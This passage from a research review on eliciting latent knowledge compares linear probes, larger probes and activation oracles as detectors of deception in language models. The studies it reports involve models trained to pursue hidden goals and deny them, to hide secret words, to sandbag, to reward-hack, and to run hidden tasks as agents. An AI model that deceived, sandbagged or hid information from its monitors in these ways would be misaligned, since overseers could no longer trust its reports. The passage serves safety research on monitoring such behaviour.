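In ally trials, a boundary along the true bit, the prescribed answer or any mixture of the two separates the cases perfectly. Changing the wording changes the activations, so the same fitting procedure can produce a different boundary. It is unclear which part of the wording is responsible. The model lied to rivals at almost the same rate under two versions of the wording (80.3 and 80.5 per cent), yet the new probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

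Both probes were logistic regressions on the final layer, with the same number of weights and the same penalty on large weights. Any measure of the design's capacity, including its accuracy on random labels, would therefore be the same for both. A measure of the learned weights, such as their norm, could differ, but it would not necessarily be smaller for the truthful probe.

Freezing a probe does not work in every case. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, probes fitted on the original game and then frozen scored as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000.

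Using only linear probes did help answer another question, whether the true bit was still in the activations when the model lied. The linear probe trained on both allies and rivals had ranked every rival trial correctly. The true bit equals the prescribed answer for an ally and its opposite for a rival, so a probe with a hidden layer could have computed it from the prescribed answer and the listener's role. A linear probe cannot combine the two in this way, so the activations must have held something more, possibly just a copy of the bit from the prompt.

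*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found a similar dependence on wording in probes meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël used difference-in-means probes, which have no weights to tune, and placed the same tasks inside 36 pairs of prompts, each contrasting a test with ordinary use. Directions built from the same pair but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. Depending on the pair, larger models appeared either more or less aware of being tested. Even a probe with almost no freedom to fit its data can therefore pick up whatever distinguishes its training examples.

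### Linear and larger probes

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared four sizes of probe on models much closer to those in current use. They collected 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement the assistant should know is false. The conversation itself always shows which label is correct, for example because the assistant contradicts the result of a tool it has just used.

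The experimenters then tested the probes on AI agents that performed an ordinary task and, in some runs, also a hidden task the user had not asked for. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

On most of the larger models, all four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. Kimi K3 was the exception:

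| Probe | What it reads | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | One token, several layers separately | 0.89 |
| One hidden layer of 256 units | One token, several layers separately | 0.94 |
| Covariance probe | Many tokens and layers together | 0.98 |
| Small transformer | Many tokens and layers together | 0.98 |

The first two probes read the same activations, so the difference of 0.05 between them comes from the hidden layer. The other two also read more of the conversation, so their further lead could come from capacity or the extra input. The covariance probe, which summarises how activations vary together, did as well as the larger transformer. More training data also helped, with no sign of levelling off at about 153,000 conversations.

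In these tests, a careful reader of the transcript could often spot the hidden task, so a probe that simulated such a reader would do well. Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran tests in which the transcript does not reveal the answer. They used eight versions of one model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it. When asked about various goals, each version denies having any of them, including its own. The transformer probe separated false denials from true ones with AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.997 on five versions, and 0.81 and 0.83 on two others.

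A simulator that sees only the transcript could not do this. One of the eight versions of the model also gives some evidence that the probe is not just detecting questions that touch on the subject of the model's special training. This version promotes a fictional cloud provider to business customers and behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94 per cent of its false denials to business customers and flagged only 2 per cent of its denials to free users, although the questions concerned the same goal.

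On the eighth version, trained to underperform at mathematics, the probe scored only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the goal, and the score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but the case shows that in all such tests, experimenters can know what they trained a model to do without knowing what it believes.

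In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found that more capacity helped less consistently. They trained probes on 1,000 synthetic examples of deception and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The probes included a linear one, which was an ordinary logistic regression, and a quadratic one, which added products of pairs of activations. On Mistral Small, the average AUROC was 0.47 for the linear probe and 0.42 for the quadratic one. On Gemma 2 27B, it was 0.49 for the linear probe and 0.54 for the quadratic one.

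Both probes were mostly wrong in one of the tests on Mistral, in which the model denies knowing how to do something dangerous. The linear probe scored 0.14 and 0.13 at two depths, and the quadratic probe scored 0.16 and 0.12. A logistic regression trained on examples of the same kind of lie scored 0.94 and 0.95, though it read the activations after a follow-up question instead of during the lie. The failure therefore seems to come from the training examples. Changing the type of lie in the training data also changed the results, and training on a mixture of all types never gave the best results.

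### Restricting a probe to a few directions

If a probe fails because it relies on features peculiar to its training examples, withholding those features may help. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained linear probes on role-played deception and tested them on other kinds, including sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and reports that conceal insider trading.

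The researchers first found the activations' principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along each. They then let the probe use only some of the first 100. One method added components one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the score on labelled examples of the new kind of deception. The probe's weights still came only from the role-playing data.

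| Directions the probe may use | Insider trading reports (AUROC) | Sandbagging (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| About 15, chosen with labels from the new task | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| 19, chosen by a language model from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |

The smaller probes did much better because of which components they kept, and a limit on rank or on the number of inputs does not determine that. When Yoo and Skapars kept the same number of components but chose those with the most variation, the results were far worse. Choosing the components to which the original probe gave the most weight was no better than using all of them.

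Developers have no labels for hard cases to help them choose. The method in the last row of the table avoids this problem. A language model looked at the training examples at the two extremes of each component, described the difference in words, and rated how likely it was to carry over to other kinds of deception. This closed 78 per cent of the gap on insider trading reports and 25 per cent on sandbagging. In ELK, however, a direction for the diamond's location and a direction for a viewer's belief would have the same human-labelled cases at their extremes, so a judge that saw only those cases would have no basis for describing the two differently.

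### Reading the model's own answer

A probe can be accurate even when it isn't needed. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. Linear probes distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964 when tested on forms of argument absent from their training.

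This looks like knowledge that only a probe can reach, but most of it was already in the model's output. A language model gives each possible next word a score, and here the answer depends on the margin, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no":

m(x) = u · h(x)

where h(x) is the final layer's activations and u is a fixed list of weights. The margin is itself a linear probe, built into the model. It ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887 and no extra training. The model always said "yes" because its margins were all above zero, by 4.6 standard deviations on average. Moving the threshold, which is a single number, raised its accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. The separate probe added only 0.076 to the AUROC, and on an 8-billion-parameter model only 0.008.

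The same comparison between the margin and the probe distinguishes three situations. If the margin ranks answers well, only a better threshold is needed. If the probe does well and the margin does not, the model has information that its answers do not express. If both do poorly, there may be no such information to find. In a maze task, the model had to determine whether an ant ended at a given position after a series of moves. On long paths both did poorly, with the margin scoring 0.538 and the probe 0.581. On short paths the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

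Villuri and colleagues also tested how much a probe could learn from the plausibility of a conclusion alone. With the premises removed, a probe still scored 0.817. When the invalid conclusions only swapped the roles of the people or things in the valid ones, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. Much of the overall result therefore came from how plausible the conclusions sound, the kind of cue a human simulator would use. In another test, the model wrote its own conclusions, and ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness better than the probes did.

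Hollinsworth and colleagues made a similar comparison for their models with hidden goals. The model's tendency to acknowledge a falsehood had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight versions, slightly above the transformer probe's 0.908. But on the agents with hidden tasks, the best probes detected more unwanted actions than the models' answers did. Mallen and colleagues' probes also easily outperformed the model's output in Bob's contexts, where the model had been trained to answer wrongly. The case for a separate reporter is strongest when training has pushed a model's answers away from its latent knowledge, as developers fear in ELK.

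### What took the place of the human simulator

The table gathers the main comparisons. Scores are AUROCs unless it says otherwise.

| Study | Reporter | Training cases | Hard cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Seven kinds of linear probe | Alice's easy questions | Bob's hard questions | Best 0.79; a probe that follows Bob, 0.53 |
| Roger and colleagues | Linear probes and whole models | Stories without tampering | Real and faked successes | Trusted-set probes below 0.5; probe with true labels near 1 |
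| Burns and colleagues | All of GPT-4 | Labels from a much weaker model | New questions with true answers | About half of the gap; nearly 80% with a confidence term |
| Jayabahu | Two linear probes | Truthful answers to allies | Lies to rivals | 0.080 and 0.986 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Linear, one hidden layer, covariance, transformer | Falsehoods evident from the conversation | Hidden tasks, Kimi K3 | 0.89, 0.94, 0.98, 0.98 |
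| Moustafa and colleagues | Linear and quadratic probes | Synthetic deception | Four other kinds of lie | Mistral 0.47 and 0.42; Gemma 0.49 and 0.54 |
| Yoo and Skapars | Linear probes on all or some directions | Role-played deception | Insider trading reports | All 0.706; best few 0.929 |
| Villuri and colleagues | Linear probe and the model's own margin | Some forms of argument | Other forms of argument | 0.964 and 0.887 (0.6B); 0.989 and 0.980 (8B) |

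Lower capacity did not reliably help in any of these comparisons. Larger probes were sometimes better and sometimes worse, and probes of the same size gave opposite answers when trained on different examples. Training data and layer had larger effects, which appeared in several independent studies. Developers who can run only a few experiments would probably learn more by varying the training examples and the layer than the size of the probe.

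These experiments provide less evidence on whether a small reporter would avoid simulating a human, because few of them gave the reporter a human to simulate. In Mallen and colleagues' design, Bob gets even some of the easy questions wrong, so a probe that read his opinion would fail in training. The alternative to the truth that fits the labels is the model's own output, as in Jayabahu's game. Roger and colleagues' setup comes closest to ELK, since its measurements are always right in training and sometimes wrong afterwards. But a reporter can predict the three measurements without modeling how a person would interpret them. Burns and colleagues did have a fallible judge, but there was little reason to expect GPT-4 to represent it.

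The truth may also be easier to recover when a model's errors are planted than when they are natural. A model instructed to state the opposite of the truth almost certainly has to represent the truth somewhere in its activations. Mallen and colleagues found the truth largely intact there, with a probe trained on true labels in Bob's contexts recovering 98 per cent of the gap. They mostly fine-tuned their models by adding a small correction to the original weights. When they retrained all the weights instead, the share of the gap that difference-in-means probes recovered from easy questions fell from 68 to 57 per cent, although the average over all methods fell only from 56 to 53. A predictor in ELK is not instructed to state the opposite of the truth, and it may never represent the diamond's location separately from what the camera will show.

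The most natural falsehoods in these studies came from models developed in China, which often repeat the Chinese government's position on politically sensitive questions. No experimenter planted these answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues had a model from another country judge which answers were false, and all four probe designs scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. It is encouraging that the linear probe was enough here, but the judge could recognise the falsehoods, and they involved ordinary human concepts. Every experiment in the table involves such concepts, because researchers can score a reporter only on facts they can state themselves. None of them tests the kind of ontology mismatch that could make the direct translator large.

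## Reporters that are themselves language models

Most of the reporters in these experiments answer one question, fixed before training, with a number. A verbaliser is a language model that takes activations from another model, called the target, as part of its input and describes them or answers questions about them in words. The target corresponds to the predictor in ELK. A verbaliser is closer than any probe to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined, but it is also far more capable of working out answers by itself.

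### How the activations get in

The simplest method, Patchscopes, usually involves no training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* The experimenter runs the target on a text and copies its activations for the text's last token at one layer. The experimenter then runs the verbaliser, usually another copy of the same model, on a prompt such as "The name of the city is", replacing its activations for one token with the copied ones. The verbaliser completes the sentence.

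Latent interpretation tuning inserts the target's activations for every token of the text into the verbaliser's first layer and fine-tunes the verbaliser on questions and answers. In the training examples, an instruction gives an assistant some trait or rule, and the verbaliser has to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the assistant's activations.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use more varied training questions. An oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations come from, a row of placeholder tokens and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds the target's activations v to the oracle's own activations h at each placeholder:

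h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula scales v to the length of h without changing its direction, so activations from any layer arrive at a similar size. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing h with v, but activations at the placeholders then grew 100,000-fold during training.

An oracle's training set has about a million examples of three kinds.

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
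|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 64,000 | Answers to questions about an assistant's instructions |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes or no, for example on whether a statement is true or a review is positive |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | The words just before or after the ones whose activations it receives |

The answers for context prediction come from the text itself, so researchers can make as many examples as they want without labelling any. All the training activations come from the original target. Karvonen and colleagues then use the oracle, without more training, on versions of the target that they or others have fine-tuned.

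### Good scores without activations

Li and colleagues asked whether a verbaliser's correct answers come from the target's internal processing or only from the target's input text. They used six kinds of factual question from earlier work on verbalisers, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. Llama 3.1 8B was both target and verbaliser. For comparison, they gave the same model the input text and the question, without activations.

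| Method | What the answering model receives | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Latent interpretation tuning | Activations of every token | 0.64 |
| Patchscopes | Activations of one token | 0.38 |
| Text-only baseline | The input text | 0.64 |
| Inversion | Text rebuilt from the activations of every token | 0.64 |

The text-only baseline matched latent interpretation tuning and easily beat Patchscopes. On another model, Ministral 8B, it beat both, scoring 0.68 against 0.61 for latent interpretation tuning and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

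A verbaliser receives activations instead of text, so it could answer in the same way only if the activations preserve the text well enough. Li and colleagues checked this with an inversion test, in which they trained another copy of Llama 3 on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations. They then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama 3, which did as well as it had with the original text.

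Inversion worked less well from a single token's activations. Answers based on the rebuilt text averaged at most 0.31, below Patchscopes. But Patchscopes had one attempt per layer of the verbaliser and was marked correct if any attempt contained the answer. With only one attempt, Patchscopes averaged about 0.10.

Given these results, a high score on such questions is no evidence that verbalisers do anything other than rebuild the text, an explanation researchers call text inversion. The results do not prove that verbalisers work this way.

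### Different knowledge in the two models

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbaliser's, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a set of facts about invented people. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. They fine-tuned the target, but not the verbaliser, on biographies and interviews containing these facts. They then gave the target questions about these people, and the verbaliser had to answer them from the target's activations.

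The dataset has three versions. In the original, the facts fit what a person's name suggests, so a model can partly guess them. The shuffled version breaks this link by swapping facts between people. In the fantasy version, the names and answers are both made up. The table gives the average accuracy over the six kinds of fact.

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | Latent interpretation tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
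| Original | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The verbalisers were most accurate when they could guess the answer from the name. Patchscopes kept some accuracy on the shuffled facts, probably because it had many attempts at questions with few plausible answers, such as a favourite sport. When a verbaliser read from a target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones.

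Li and colleagues then taught the verbaliser a larger fantasy dataset, with at most ten possible answers to each question. When the target had learned the same facts, latent interpretation tuning averaged 0.24 and Patchscopes 0.35. When the target had learned none of them, the averages were 0.27 and 0.37. Guessing accounts for some of these scores, but a verbaliser that only translated the target's knowledge should have done worse when the target hadn't learned the facts. Li and colleagues conclude that a verbaliser trained this way is too expressive and makes up answers from its own knowledge.

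PersonaQA may be a harsh test, because the target may not retrieve a person's favourite food until it needs to state it. A linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25 on the larger dataset. In Karvonen and colleagues' own version, the targets answered over 80 per cent of open questions correctly but did little better than chance when the same questions were put in yes-or-no form. The oracles recovered some of the targets' knowledge, though not much. Reading only the activations for "My name is" and the name, they gave the right answer about 14 per cent of the time on open models, compared with 5 per cent for an untrained verbaliser. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35 per cent.

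### Own knowledge and human simulation

A verbaliser that answers from its own knowledge works much like a human simulator. Both recover the target's input and infer an answer from it themselves, without using the target's conclusions.

Unlike the human simulator, which answers as a person would, the verbaliser gives its own view. Suppose a verbaliser reconstructed the SmartVault's footage and list of actions from the predictor's activations. If it were as capable as the predictor, it might work out for itself that the camera shows a fake. Its answer would then be true, but it would not be evidence of what the predictor knows. A less capable verbaliser would make mistakes, but not necessarily the ones a person watching the footage would make.

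PersonaQA has no fallible judge, so it cannot test whether training on people's labels turns a verbaliser into a human simulator. That change might need very little training, because a language model has already learned a lot about how people talk and what they believe.

### Why the number of weights misleads

Karvonen and colleagues fine-tune an oracle on open models by adding a low-rank update to each weight matrix. The update is the product of two thin matrices and has a rank of at most 64. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-64 update contains 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 numbers, about 3 per cent of the matrix's 16.8 million. Patchscopes trains no weights when it works between two copies of one model. Counting only trained weights would therefore rank it as simpler than a linear probe, even though its verbaliser can write about almost any subject.

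Counting all the weights doesn't help either. Li and colleagues' verbaliser had the same number of weights before and after it learned about the invented people, but it could answer questions about them by itself only afterwards. The training questions matter too. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares two oracles that differ only in their training data. The AUROC for detecting reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, was 0.808 for the first and 0.950 for the second. But the second had a worse average over five tests (0.817 against 0.849).

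Codelength also omits what the verbaliser learned in pretraining if it counts only the update. GPT-2, for example, memorised random labels mostly with its pretrained weights. A simpler reporter might have to reuse the predictor's knowledge of people, but a verbaliser already has its own from pretraining, so it could simulate people even if the predictor represented nothing about them.

Pretraining may also make translation easier. A verbaliser that starts as a copy of the target has later layers that already process activations like the target's. When Li and colleagues used latent interpretation tuning to train Ministral to read Llama's activations, it averaged only 0.08 on the six kinds of factual question, compared with 0.64 when Llama read its own. A small update could therefore select either a translator or a simulator, and we can't tell which from the size of the update.

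### What expressive reporters can read

The clearest evidence that verbalisers read more than text comes from tests on models trained to keep a secret. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about one secret word without ever saying it. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle had not learned it in training, which used only the original model. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading activations.

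*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter test with another kind of verbaliser. Three targets, each hiding a different secret word, processed the same text, so text inversion would have given the same answer for all three. The verbaliser named each target's own secret word at 12 to 25 per cent of the positions in the text.

With an expressive reporter, researchers also don't need to know the question in advance. A probe needs labelled examples for each question and can choose only among the answers in them, while researchers can ask an oracle a new question in words. Karvonen and colleagues subtracted an original model's activations from those of a fine-tuned version on the same harmless prompt, then asked the oracle to describe what was happening in the text. An auditing agent that used these descriptions scored about 2 out of 5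 on average, the score given for correctly naming the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice.

An oracle can in principle read things that a linear probe cannot. It has dozens of layers in which to combine activations, so it could learn the multiplication that linear probes could not capture on Othello-GPT. It can also combine activations from many tokens. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked oracles why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last token's activations and 2.10 from those of the last 50 tokens. The target model scored lower than 2.10 when asked the same question with the full text.

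A probe may still be the better choice for a fixed question with many labeled examples. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles further on a set of narrow tasks, and the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

### What they fail to report

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave a model problems that were either complete or lacked a necessary number. They chose 54 phrases that could occur in solutions to either kind of problem, such as "That means we only need to", and gave an activation oracle the model's activations for them. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle's answers about whether information was missing were the same for both kinds of problem. The oracle was apparently responding to the words rather than to the model's state.

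Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the particular target it will inspect can make it less accurate. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained separate oracles on these versions and on the original model. On targets that gave hints freely, the oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a target with a different secret and 35 per cent for those trained on a target with the same secret. The differences were smaller for targets that refused to discuss the word.

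A linear probe on the oracle's own late activations could still identify the word far more often than chance, so the oracle had not lost it. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the fine-tuning update from the oracle's middle layers, the probability of the right answer partly recovered. The oracle also kept its blind spot on new targets. When a new target hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a target hiding "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one.

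The cause is unclear. The secret may have left a trace in every training example, whatever the right answer was, so the oracle learned to ignore it. A reporter in ELK has to train on its own predictor, so it might likewise learn to ignore anything the predictor represents in every training case.

### Which answers to trust

Oracles answer even when they have little information to base an answer on. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to measure an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones for four oracles.

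| Measure of confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the best word from a list of the 20 possible secrets | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among twenty sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the word the oracle wrote | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" when asked how confident it is | 0.64–0.81 |
| Number from 0 to 100 that the oracle wrote | 0.40–0.53 |

Having the oracles choose from the list also raised accuracy from 22–43 per cent to 53–65 per cent. When they answered in free text, they often wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password", although the right word was fairly probable. The written numbers were useless, and the oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time.

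A model's yes-or-no answers can fail to reveal what it has detected, as in Villuri and colleagues' experiment. Bauer and colleagues tested whether an oracle could detect when a model was deferring to the user's opinion. The oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "no", but the margin between "yes" and "no" distinguished deference from non-deference with an AUROC of 0.83.

Such measures can show that an oracle is guessing, but they would not detect a human simulator. The simulator in the SmartVault example assigned a probability of 98.9 per cent to its wrong answer, so twenty sampled answers would nearly all agree.

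### Narrowing what passes

Developers can also restrict how information gets from the activations into the answer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two models. The first rebuilds the original text from an activation without seeing the question, and the second answers the question from the rebuilt text alone. People can read the rebuilt text, so they can tell whether an error arose in rebuilding the text or in answering the question. On questions about texts that Llama 3.1 8B had read, this method scored 0.61, against 0.42 for an Activation Oracle. But the method's goal is to recover the input, so in the SmartVault it would return the footage and leave out the theft.

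Natural language autoencoders test a description of an activation against the activation itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains a verbaliser to describe an activation and a second model to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The reward is higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original, as in several entries for the ELK prize. The main objection to those entries was that the reporter could pass information in code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. The rebuilt activations were almost as accurate as before, so any code must have played only a small part.

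Some descriptions said that Claude suspected it was being tested, even though Claude had not written this. Such statements were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and rarer when the tests were more realistic. But the descriptions also made many false claims about the text, and further training did not reduce these false claims.

The rebuilt activations accounted for only 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the originals. The harder of the two features in Lampinen and colleagues' network accounted for about 5 per cent of the variance in its activations. A verbaliser could leave out a fact encoded that weakly and lose very little reward.

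In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) let the language model propose concepts but not choose among them. Their method computes an activation pattern for each proposed concept and ranks the concepts by how well their patterns match the target's activation. Across five models, the right concept ranked in the top ten in 80 to 99 per cent of cases when the experimenters added it to the candidates, but in only 23 to 62 per cent when the model had to propose it. Ranking by activation reduces the influence of the model's own associations, but the method can't report a concept that the model never proposes, which would be a serious limitation in an ontology mismatch.

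### Controls for a verbaliser in the vault

Developers who train a verbaliser to answer questions about the SmartVault could train a second copy on the footage and the actions as a text-only baseline. As with simpler reporters, the verbaliser's answers would suggest latent knowledge in the predictor only if they were more accurate than the baseline's.

Researchers should run the verbaliser with no activations, which *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) recommends as a standard check. Jakkli and colleagues found that an oracle for a Chinese model sometimes revealed more about censored topics without the model's activations than with them. The oracle was a fine-tuned copy of that model and already had the facts in its weights.

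A more revealing test would give the predictor knowledge that the verbaliser lacks. Developers could copy the predictor to make the verbaliser, then teach only the predictor that some harmless-looking command freezes the camera's picture. They would then stage thefts that use the command and ask the verbaliser where the diamond is. The verbaliser could not answer from its own knowledge or by simulating an ordinary viewer, because neither it nor the viewer would know what the command does. If it reported the thefts without having trained on any such case, it would almost certainly have got the information from the predictor.

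Developers could also reverse the test by teaching only the verbaliser that a different command freezes the picture, when that command does nothing. A direct translator would keep reporting what the predictor represents, while a verbaliser that relies on its own knowledge would start reporting thefts that never happened.

Both tests depend on facts that people can state and teach. A verbaliser might pass them by translating the predictor's knowledge of camera commands, but still give the answer a person would give about a transistor trick that nobody understands.
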